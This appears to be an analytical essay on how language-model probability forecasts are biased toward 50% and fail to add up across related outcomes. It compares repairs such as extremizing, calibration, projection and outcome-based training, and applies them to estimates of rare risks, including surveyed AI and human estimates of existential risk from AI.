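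On the main test, Platt scaling raised the share of Claude's forecasts on the correct side of 50% from 80% to 83%. Stretching or shrinking forecasts around 50% can't move any of them across it, so the fit must also have corrected a lean toward Yes or No. That could explain why Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's average calibration error on Kalshi from 0.097 to 0.148, since a shift that suits one site's questions adds error on a site where a different share of questions resolve Yes.

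The calibrator did better on Kalshi, but part of its advantage may have little to do with correcting forecasts. A version given only the question and no forecast scored 0.140 on the main test, better than the 0.146 for Claude's uncorrected forecasts. It had probably learned which kinds of questions usually resolve No.

### The same rule on a newer model

A year after the AIA Forecaster report, Yuan and colleagues at the same laboratory tried the √3 rule on forecasts by GPT-5.1 with a news search. The rule raised the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. It also raised the squared error for events and their negations by 61%, but cut the squared error for larger partitions by 5%.

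The worse Brier score means that GPT-5.1's forecasts were not compressed enough for a multiplier of 1.73 to improve them. If they had no lean, their slope was probably below about 1.3. They may still have been slightly too close to fifty percent, and a smaller multiplier might have helped.

The GPT-5.1 result differs from the AIA Forecaster's partly because the AIA Forecaster applied its rule to combined forecasts, whereas the GPT-5.1 scores are for single ones. A single forecast contains random error, which sometimes makes it too extreme, and extremizing magnifies that error. Averaging ten forecasts removes much of it. The average is often too cautious, because forecasts that were too extreme no longer offset those that were too cautious. A multiplier that suits averaged forecasts can therefore be too large for single forecasts, even from the same model. Changing the model, the prompt or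 the news search can also change the slope.

The formula also explains the effects on coherence. Coherent answers for an event and its negation have log-odds that sum to zero, so they stay coherent when both log-odds are multiplied by √3. Otherwise, the rule makes the sum 1.73 times as large. Near 50%, the gap between the two probabilities' total and 100% grows by almost the same factor, so the squared error nearly triples. Near the ends of the scale, the gap can shrink. For example, answers of 5% and 90% fall 5 points short of 100% before the rule is applied and 1.6 points short afterward. A rise of 61% is a plausible average of these effects.

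In a larger partition most probabilities are below 50%, so the rule lowers them and usually lowers the total.

| Separate answers | Total | After the √3 rule | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event 60%, negation 50% | 110% | 67%, 50% | 117% |
| One outcome 87.6%, three others 10.8% each | 120% | 96.7%, 2.5% each | 104% |
| Four outcomes 25% each | 100% | 13% each | 52% |

The rule nearly corrects the second set of answers, which a forecaster with a d of 0.1 gives when the correct probabilities are 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. But it badly distorts the last set, which was already coherent. The 5% improvement is the net result of many such gains and losses.

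GPT-5.1's totals were too high on average, which we can work out from another correction that Yuan and colleagues tried. It multiplied every probability by the same constant, which also multiplies the size of nesting violations, such as a narrower event getting a higher probability than a broader one, by that constant. These violations fell by 4.94%, so the constant was about 0.951. If T is the total for a partition, the average of (T − 1)² was 0.2237 before the correction, and the average of (0.951T − 1)² was 0.1787 after it. Solving these two equations for the averages of T and T² gives an average total of about 1.28.

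The same calculation for an event and its negation gives an average total of 1.03. GPT-5.1's separate forecasts of real events therefore followed the human pattern, in which probabilities sum to about 1 for an event and its negation but to well over 1 for larger partitions. If the typical partition had four outcomes, the excess over 1 would correspond to a d of about 0.11, after allowing for a small lean toward Yes.

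A pull that strong should have made the √3 rule useful, because events forecast at 20% would then happen only about 12% of the time. Random error in single forecasts may have canceled the benefit. Or the pull may be weaker on the original questions than on the extra ones that a model wrote to complete the partitions. Only the original questions count toward the Brier score.

### Making the answers add up

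The simplest way to correct the answers for a partition is to normalize them, dividing each by their total. Another is projection, which replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance. For a partition, projection normally subtracts the same amount from every answer. The table shows the results of both methods for the forecaster with a d of 0.1.

| Repair | Likeliest outcome | Each of the other three | Total |
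|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 97% | 1% | 100% |
| None | 87.6% | 10.8% | 120% |
| Normalizing | 73% | 9% | 100% |
| Projection | 82.6% | 5.8% | 100% |

Compression already makes the forecaster's probability for the most likely outcome too low, and both repairs lower it further by bringing the total down to 100%. Normalizing doubles the total squared error, while projection cuts it by about a quarter. If the four outcomes were equally likely, the forecaster would give each 30%, and both repairs would return the correct 25%.

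If the pull were constant, a better correction would need no outcomes. Dividing the total's excess over 100% by n − 2 gives d, and (p′ − d)/(1 − 2d) then recovers the correct probabilities of 97% and 1%. But this method quickly fails when the formula does not fit. For the heart attack patient, it would change the physicians' 14% for death during the admission to −50%.

Yuan and colleagues use a hypothetical election to show the limits of projection. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

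Even then, the total squared error over the two forecasts falls, from 0.040 to 0.025. Projection can never worsen the total Brier score over a set of related questions, because the actual outcomes, coded 0 or 1, are coherent, and moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent set brings them closer to every coherent set. But someone who needs only the forecast for a narrow win may get a worse one, because all the improvement can be in the other forecast.

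In Yuan and colleagues' test, projection removed every contradiction among GPT-5.1's forecasts but improved the Brier score on the original questions by only 2.8%. They also gave GPT-5.1 the related questions, its first answers and the rules those answers had to satisfy, and asked for new answers. The new answers were perfectly coherent, but their Brier score was 4.0% worse than before. The prompt left out the evidence and reasoning behind the first answers, so GPT-5.1 had little basis for deciding which ones to change.

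### Asking about all the outcomes together

In studies by Filbry and colleagues and by Andrews and Sarkar, putting related questions in one chat removed most contradictions. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether this also improves accuracy, using problems with three possible outcomes and answers that can be calculated exactly. Four models each answered in three ways, and Jhang normalized any answers that did not total 100%.

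| Method | Average error, in points | Error before normalizing | Likeliest outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, told to total 100% | 8.67 | 9.05 | 77.7% |
| One request, no such instruction | 7.40 | 7.63 | 81.6% |
| Separate requests | 6.96 | 8.44 | 80.1% |

Asking about the outcomes together gave no clear advantage over asking separately and normalizing afterward. Telling the models to make the probabilities total 100% increased the error. The models may have adjusted their numbers to fit the total instead of estimating each probability, but the experiment did not test the cause. The differences in how often the models picked the most likely outcome were too small to be statistically reliable.

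The separate answers totaled 100.3% on average, so there was almost no subadditivity on these problems. Normalizing still cut the answers' average error by 1.5 points, because the totals for individual problems were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It might help less when every answer is biased upward in the same way, as in the example with the 97% favorite.

In the same study, Jhang asked models about an event B and the combination "B and A", either separately or together. Asking about them together lowered the probability of the combination relative to B by 2.3 to 3.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The combination can't be more probable than B, so the change is in the right direction, but it is small.

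### Asking for several weighted estimates

If a model's single probability tends to be too extreme, one remedy is to ask it for several, each with a weight, and average them. Jhang's earlier study found that this moved answers to everyday questions away from 0% and 100%. Jhang also found that it could make answers worse on problems with exact answers.

In some problems, the models had to update a probability on new evidence by Bayes' rule. In others, they were given either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and had to find the combined rate. The figures are average errors in percentage points.

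| Request | Updating on evidence | Combining two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Arithmetic in steps, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weighted estimates doubled the error on the updating problems. When Jhang averaged the same answers equally, the error changed by only about 0.05 points. But the error was 2.75 points lower when the request did not mention weights. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates the models wrote.

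Jhang's data do not show why. The reason may be that these problems have a single right answer, so a model asked for several different estimates has to give some wrong ones. If the right answer is near 0%, there is more room for errors above it than below. For example, if the right answer is 8%, estimates of 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 30% average 12%. The method can therefore create the pull toward 50% that extremizing is meant to remove.

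Weighted estimates were better than a single number on the group problems, but most of that gain came from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Working through the arithmetic was best on both kinds of problems, but this is rarely possible for a real forecast because the numbers to multiply aren't given.

### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging several runs of the same question is a safer use of multiple estimates. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the average forecast never scores worse than the runs' average score. If one run gives 0% and another gives 100%, their scores average 0.5 whether or not the event happens, while the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In the AIA Forecaster, a single run scored 0.1182 and the average forecast from ten runs scored 0.1140. Taking the median instead, or dropping the highest and lowest runs, made almost no difference.

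Yuan and colleagues found a larger gain with GPT-5.1. Ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6% and cut the squared error for an event and its negation by 76%, but cut the error for larger partitions by only 21%.

This difference reflects how much of each error is random. Averaging separate runs removes most of the random error, because the runs miss in different directions, but it can't remove an upward bias that every run shares. GPT-5.1's probabilities totaled 1.03 on average for complements and 1.28 for partitions, when both should total 1, so averaging could remove much less of the partition error.

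### A model that reconciles the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to correct GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, including its negation, the other outcomes in its partition if it had one, and a chain of narrower and broader events. GPT-5.1 researched and answered each question separately. Qwen then read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and gave a new probability for each question.

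The training gave about equal weight to three penalties: the Brier score on the original questions, the size of any contradictions, and the distance from GPT-5.1's first answers. On 1,587 later ForecastBench questions, the reconciler improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut contradictions by 82% to 90%.

Results from versions of the reconciler with parts missing suggest that the gain in accuracy did not come from removing the contradictions. The table shows changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

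| Version | Brier score | Partition error | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconciler | −9.3% | −90% | −83% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −67% | −37% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −57% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −87% | −79% |

Without the reasoning, the model still removed most contradictions but lost most of its gain in accuracy. Removing the penalty for contradictions did not change its accuracy. The gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from a trained model rereading the evidence, and coherence was a largely separate benefit. Ten sets of reasoning about the same question worked almost as well as reasoning about related questions.

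The full reconciler's accuracy gain over averaging ten runs was also not statistically significant (p = 0.21), but its forecasts were clearly more coherent. It is therefore most useful to someone who needs several related forecasts to be consistent with each other, and less useful to someone who needs a single accurate forecast.

### Training on real outcomes

The methods so far correct forecasts after a model has made them. Another approach is to train the model on questions whose answers are now known. If an event has probability q and the model answers p, a reward equal to minus the Brier score averages

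−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p²,

which is highest when p equals q. This reward therefore gives no lasting advantage to an answer that is too cautious or too bold.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model this way on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 software-generated ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date. On 1,265 later questions, the averaged forecasts of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, and calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the market price scored 0.151. Averaging accounts for some of the gain, but a version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions had already reached 0.199.

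A small change in how training uses the reward can undo this. The standard version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event has a 5% chance and the model tries two answers, 0% and 5%. The 0% answer earns 0.0025 more if the event does not happen and 0.0975 less if it does, so 5% earns more on average, as it should. But with only two answers, dividing by the spread makes every difference in reward the same size, so the model learns to answer 0%, which earns more 95% of the time.

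In the experiments, the standard algorithm without safeguards put 39% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 8% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Training on outcomes can therefore replace compression toward 50% with overconfidence if the algorithm discards the size of the errors.

Training also improved a larger model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, using the Brier score without that division. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. In terms of probability, the model typically gave 65% to the actual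 outcome before training and 69% after.

Mantic's score combines calibration with knowledge, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better calibration. Training without Mantic's prepared research and its tools for building a forecast added 3 points instead of 7. The training questions also ran to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so the model may have learned facts about the test period.

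Improvements from this kind of training don't always carry over to new questions. Dai and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained on outcomes. On the main test, which used Metaculus and Polymarket questions, it scored 0.137, better than the original model's 0.158. On Kalshi questions, it scored 0.258, worse than the original's 0.238, and its calibration error was also higher. A smaller trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, improved on both sets. When the researchers applied Platt scaling to the trained Qwen model on the main test, its score worsened from 0.137 to 0.138, probably because little miscalibration remained.

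Neither Mantic nor the 2025 paper measured whether training on outcomes makes separate forecasts add up. The closest evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose reconciler removed many contradictions even without a penalty for them. But the reconciler was given the related forecasts, which a model answering each question alone would not have.

### Which repair addresses which bias

| Repair | Compression toward 50% | Probabilities that do not add up | Main weakness |
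|---|---|---|---|
| Extremizing by a fixed amount | Reduces it if the slope is well above 1 | Can make them better or worse | Harms forecasts that are only slightly compressed |
| Platt scaling fitted to past outcomes | Reduces it, and also corrects a lean or overconfidence | Not designed for this | May fail on a new model or new kinds of questions |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | Can correct errors in either direction, but its test forecasts were overconfident | Not tested | Needs thousands of resolved questions |
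| Normalizing | Does not remove it, and can push a likely outcome further from its correct value | Corrects the total for a partition | Can increase the overall error |
| Asking about all outcomes together | Not tested | Often removes most contradictions | No clear gain in accuracy |
| Asking for several weighted estimates | Can add to it | Not designed for this | Doubled the error on some exact problems |
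| Projection | Not designed for this | Removes every contradiction that it covers | Ignores the evidence behind each forecast |
| Averaging repeated runs | Can add to it | Removes random errors but not a shared pull | Costs several times as much |
| Trained reconciler | Improves accuracy, with no separate result for compression | Removes most contradictions | Needs related questions and resolved training data |
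| Training on outcomes | Can correct errors in either direction | Not tested for separate questions | Some algorithms produce overconfidence |

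## What do the biases mean for forecasts of rare risks and of risks from AI?

An error of about three percentage points hardly matters in a forecast near 50%, but it can make a small risk look many times larger than it is. Suppose a disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 3%. The expected loss is $1 billion, but anyone who trusts the model will estimate it at $30 billion.

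This error has little effect on the Brier score. A wrong probability worsens the expected score by the square of its distance from the true one. Forecasting 3% when the true probability is 0.1% therefore worsens it by (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008, slightly less than forecasting 53% when the true probability is 50%. The gap in Brier score between the best models and superforecasters in late 2025 was 0.017, about twenty times the effect of this error.

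The logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is more sensitive. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*, use it for rare weather events. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected cost of the error is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

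Under the logarithmic score, forecasting 3% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.026 to the expected penalty, while forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 3% adds 0.073. The Brier score penalizes the two errors equally.

Testing forecasts of rare events requires many events, whichever score is used. If a model gives 3% to 100 unrelated events and none of them happens, its forecasts look too high, because a calibrated forecaster would see that result only about 5% of the time. If the forecasts were 0.3%, it would take about 1,000 events, none of them happening, to raise the same doubt.

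Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that forecasts of rare events are accurate either, because the error on rare events depends on how the pull toward 50% varies with the probability. In the formula with a constant d, a d of 0.03 turns 20% into 21.8%, a change too small to see in most calibration plots, but it turns 0.1% into 3.1%. Halving every log-odds also turns 0.1% into 3.1%, but it turns 20% into 33%, an error that would be easy to detect on a benchmark.

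### Rare events in simulated worlds

Simulations avoid the shortage because researchers can replay the same world many times and count how often an event happens. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports such a test of 24 models. On its rare-event questions, the true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model scored better than a constant forecast of 5%, though that forecast had an advantage because it was chosen with the range of true probabilities in mind.

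By the formula, these averages correspond to a d between 0.04 and 0.29. Compression may not be the only cause. A forecast for an event with a true probability of 1.5% has far more room to be too high than too low, so even random errors will raise the average. A shared lean toward Yes is a less likely cause, because on questions with middling probabilities some models' forecasts were too high and others' were too low. More capable models overestimated rare events less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between capability and average forecast. The size of the bias also depended on how the researchers asked for the probability.

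The choice of score can reverse a ranking of models. In the study by Merrill and colleagues, more capable models did worse on long-range numeric forecasts, but they did better when the researchers reduced the forecasts to the probability of passing a single threshold and computed Brier scores. The errors that worsened their numeric scores were in the upper tail, which a single threshold can miss. A good Brier score on yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't guarantee good forecasts of extremes. The reversal is not universal, since more capable models also did better on the numeric questions in *ForecastBench-Sim*.

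### What 241 models answered about AI

Many people now ask models to forecast human extinction, although no one can check such a forecast against repeated outcomes. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asks how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

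Each model had to give a probability between 0 and 1, with as many decimal places as it needed, and a range it was 90% confident contained the probability. It also had to pick the most likely cause from a list of four and write a short explanation. Kauk ran every model without web access, five times at each reasoning setting it offers, and compared the answers at the default settings with the researchers' answers.

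| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did, partly because each model's figure is the mean of five runs, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from models would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, which is still a quarter of the researchers'.

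More expensive models gave higher probabilities. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, and estimates that a typical model's answer rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models did not give higher or lower answers than older ones, but they agreed more closely with one another. The standard deviation of the answers was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for later ones.

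Longer reasoning barely changed the probability but widened the range, mostly upward. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper limit was 1.5 points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting.

When asked for the main cause, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%. They almost never chose accidents within organizations or deliberate misuse.

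### Repetition, training or judgment

The models may be repeating what people have published. In 18% of the explanations, the model mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and in others it may have relied on published estimates without mentioning them. Repetition would also explain why the answers cluster, since models learn from much of the same text. The answers don't match this survey, though, in which the researchers' median was 5%. Kauk suggests that the answers reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by alignment, the training that fits a model's behavior to its developer's aims.

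Preference fine-tuning could produce a figure near 10% by itself. Raters might consider an answer of 0.01% dismissive, 60% alarmist, and 10% concerned but measured. This is a guess, because Kauk did not compare models before and after this training.

The main evidence for judgment is that more expensive models gave higher answers. If stronger models understand better what AI systems can do, their higher answers might reflect that knowledge. But a model that was working out the risk would probably change its answer after thinking longer, and on average the models did not, though individual models may have moved in opposite directions.

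Compression is a fourth possibility. A model with a d of 0.1 gives 10% for an event whose correct probability is zero. If compression instead divides log-odds by √3, reversing the extremizing rule that Alur and colleagues used, an answer of 10% corresponds to a correct probability of 2.2%.

Two of Kauk's results make it unlikely that a uniform pull toward 50% produced the 10%. One model in twenty answered below 3.5%, which a d of 0.1 would not allow. If compression were inflating the answers, stronger models should also have given lower ones, as they did for the rare events in *ForecastBench-Sim*, but the more expensive models gave higher ones. The price result doesn't rule out compression, because the more expensive models might be less compressed and also have higher underlying estimates of the risk.

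Kauk's study wasn't designed to test for either bias, and its results can't be used to do so. Kauk used a single English prompt, so we can't compare answers across wordings, and never asked for the probability that humanity would avoid such an outcome. Each model picked one cause instead of giving each of the four a probability, so we can't check whether the probabilities of the causes add up to the total.

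### The same beliefs in three forms

A well-known human estimate shows how much the form of the question could matter. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

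The last two columns show what a forecaster with the same beliefs would answer if a pull toward 50% distorted every number. One sets d to 0.1, which turns p into 0.8p + 0.1, and the other divides the log-odds by √3.

| Step | Carlsmith | d of 0.1 | Log-odds divided by √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 62% | 59% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 74% | 69% |
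| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 42% | 44% |
| Some deployed systems seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 62% | 59% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 42% | 44% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 86% | 85% |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%. Someone could also ask the compressed forecaster about the same event in one direct question, or in separate questions about four equally likely, mutually exclusive pathways. Each pathway should get about 1.3%.

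| Form of the question | No compression | d of 0.1 | Log-odds divided by √3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, multiplied | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| One direct question | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Four pathways, added | 5% | 44% | 30% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the risk. The forecaster has the same beliefs in every row, but when d is 0.1 the highest answer is ten times the lowest. Splitting the event into steps adds little error because the steps lie on both sides of 50%, so the pull toward 50% raises some probabilities and lowers others. The pull raises the probabilities of all four pathways, however, and summing them adds those errors together.

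### Carlsmith's own checks

Carlsmith lists three ways multiplying the probabilities of steps can mislead. People may not adjust each probability enough for the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the result. And the conclusion can be true even if some steps are false, which makes the product a lower bound. For this last reason, Carlsmith would raise the 5% by perhaps one or two percentage points.

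As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. With a d of 0.1, those steps would become 62%, 38% and 26%, and multiply to 6%. A compressed forecaster would therefore give 4% with six steps, 6% with three and 14% with one. Carlsmith's own answers did not rise with fewer steps, but that is weak evidence because Carlsmith deliberately made them consistent.

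Another check was to reverse every step and ask how likely things are to go well. This can detect a bias toward Yes, but not a pull toward 50%, because that pull distorts a step and its opposite by equal amounts. If a forecaster adds three percentage points to every answer, Carlsmith's six steps give a 7.0% chance of catastrophe in their original form but imply 3.7% in the reversed form.

Carlsmith put little weight on the exact figure. Low and high guesses for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022, a year after releasing the report, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

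### The multiple-stage fallacy

The dispute over such estimates predates Carlsmith's report. In an early 2016 essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to listing many steps, assigning each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a very small number.

Yudkowsky's main example was an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump got through the first four. By Silver's numbers, his chance of getting through the last two was then 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

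The essay describes three faults. First, forecasters use a step's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that every earlier step has happened, and even those who know the rule find it hard to imagine how much a run of surprising successes would change their minds. Second, forecasters overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, people prefer probabilities in the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely.

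The preference for the middle is compression, but it explains only a small part of Silver's error. Two steps that should each get 86% have a joint probability of 74%. With a d of 0.1, each becomes 79%, and the product falls to 62%, not 25%. Most of the difference must have another source, probably the information from Trump's early victories. Trump's nomination also doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

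Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each step's probability was in fact conditional on the earlier steps, and that the estimate left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest. Kaufman also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

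Several readers sided with Kaufman. One objected that calling the method a fallacy let a critic dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. Another comment quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, who recalled that the top forecasters multiplied the probabilities of steps all the time.

Another reader defended part of the criticism, noting that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the early stages of cryonics would go well. If they did go well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would lower the risk of failure at most of the later stages. It is very difficult to adjust each of about 30 probability estimates for such a change.

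*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Yudkowsky's objection to lists of alternative routes to an event. If each route gets a moderate-sounding probability, a long list can make almost anything look likely. The four-pathway answer of 44% is an example.

### How much compression matters to the dispute

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, applied the objection to Carlsmith's estimate. Soares gave the steps in the three-step version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Soares thought even this was probably too low, partly because such quick estimates did not fully allow for the multiple-stage fallacy.

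A pull toward 50% would affect Soares's answer more than Carlsmith's, because all three of Soares's steps are far above 50%. With a d of 0.1, their product falls from 77% to 58%. Asking directly about the whole event would give 71%, and asking separately about four equally likely pathways to it would give a total of 101%, which is impossible for a single event.

However, compression can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%. Correcting for it would move each step away from 50%, so it would lower two of Carlsmith's three steps, the ones at 35% and 20%. Soares thinks both should be 95%, which is a disagreement about AI rather than about how people use the probability scale.

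The effect of a correction also depends on the form of the estimate. Below, each version's log-odds are multiplied by √3.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps | 5% | 6% |
| Three steps | 5% | 2% |
| One direct answer | 5% | 0.6% |

The same rule raises one version slightly and cuts another to about an eighth. Nobody has shown that any of these estimates needs the correction. The rule's measured benefit came mostly from forecasts between 20% and 80%. For Carlsmith's six steps, a preference for probabilities near 50% seems to matter less than the other two objections, about conditioning on earlier steps and about missing routes.

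### One in thirty million

Evidence from people suggests that the format of the answer can matter even more than the number of steps. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks to humanity. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). By the end, the superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave it 3%.

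The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose typical answer was 2%. It then gave the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk as "1 in X". The typical answer fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

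This doesn't show that the smaller numbers are better. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained, so they may have meant only that the risk was very low. The experiment also changed both the examples and the way people wrote their answers, so it can't show which mattered more.

The effect is far too large for a uniform pull toward 50% to explain. It suggests that many people have no stable number in mind for a remote risk and pick one that seems small on whatever scale they are using. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the risk of extinction at about 15%.

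Reference events can also help. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct. This is only one example, and Karger said his team did not yet know whether lists of reference events improve accuracy on average.

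At the time, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. These groups are more used to probabilities and may be less affected by the form of a question, but it does affect AI researchers' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey in which some researchers gave the year by which an AI milestone would have a given probability of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent but produced different answers on every prediction question, and the survey's organizers averaged them.

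A record of accurate short-term forecasts doesn't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of debate barely changed either side's views.

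Language models may not react as the public did. Kauk let them use any number of decimal places, and most still answered close to 10%. But Kauk gave them no reference events and did not ask for an answer in the form "1 in X". Until someone runs that comparison on models, the answer format could be as much a reason for their 10% as it was for the public's 2%.

### What a user can do

Someone who needs a model's estimate of a rare risk should ask for it in several forms, each in a new chat so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Reasonable forms include the event, its negation, a chain of conditional steps, and a list of exclusive outcomes with a separate question about each. The list needs an entry for causes that nobody has named and another for the event not happening. Asking once for a percentage and once for "1 in X" is also worthwhile. Running each question several times helps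 separate the effect of the wording from random variation. In Kauk's data, nearly half of the variation among single answers came from differences between runs of the same model.

The user next adds up the probabilities, first for the event and its negation, to check for a lean toward Yes, and then for the full list of outcomes. In the example with a d of 0.1, the four pathways total 44% and "no catastrophe" gets 86%. The sum is 130%, which implies a d of 0.1. The user then has reason to doubt an answer of 14%, because 10 points of it could come from the pull.

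Subtracting those 10 points and reporting the rest works only if the pull is constant. In the version that divides log-odds by √3, the five answers add up to about 114%, which implies a d of about 0.05. Correcting the direct answer of 16% with that d gives 12%, more than twice the right answer of 5%.

The separate outcomes must also not overlap. Kauk's four causes can interact, so a question about each should ask for the chance that a catastrophe happens and that this cause is the main one. Otherwise the probabilities could add up to more than the total even if each one were correct. For a chain of steps, each question should describe the earlier steps as facts and ask what else would probably be true in such a world. The user should estimate separately how much of the risk lies outside the chain.

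Testing a model on events with known frequencies can show how it handles small probabilities, but lightning deaths are a poor choice because the model may have memorized the figure. Simulated events like those in *ForecastBench-Sim* are better because the answers don't appear in any text. Good forecasts of simulated events would still be limited evidence that a model can forecast human extinction, which has no comparable record.

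Finally, the user should report the whole range, with the wording that produced each number, instead of an average or the most convenient figure. A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a $10 billion program would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss. The program is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so answers of 4%, 14% and 44% all support it. If the answers run from 1 in 30 million to 2%, some fall below 1% and some above, and the user needs evidence other than the model's answers to decide.
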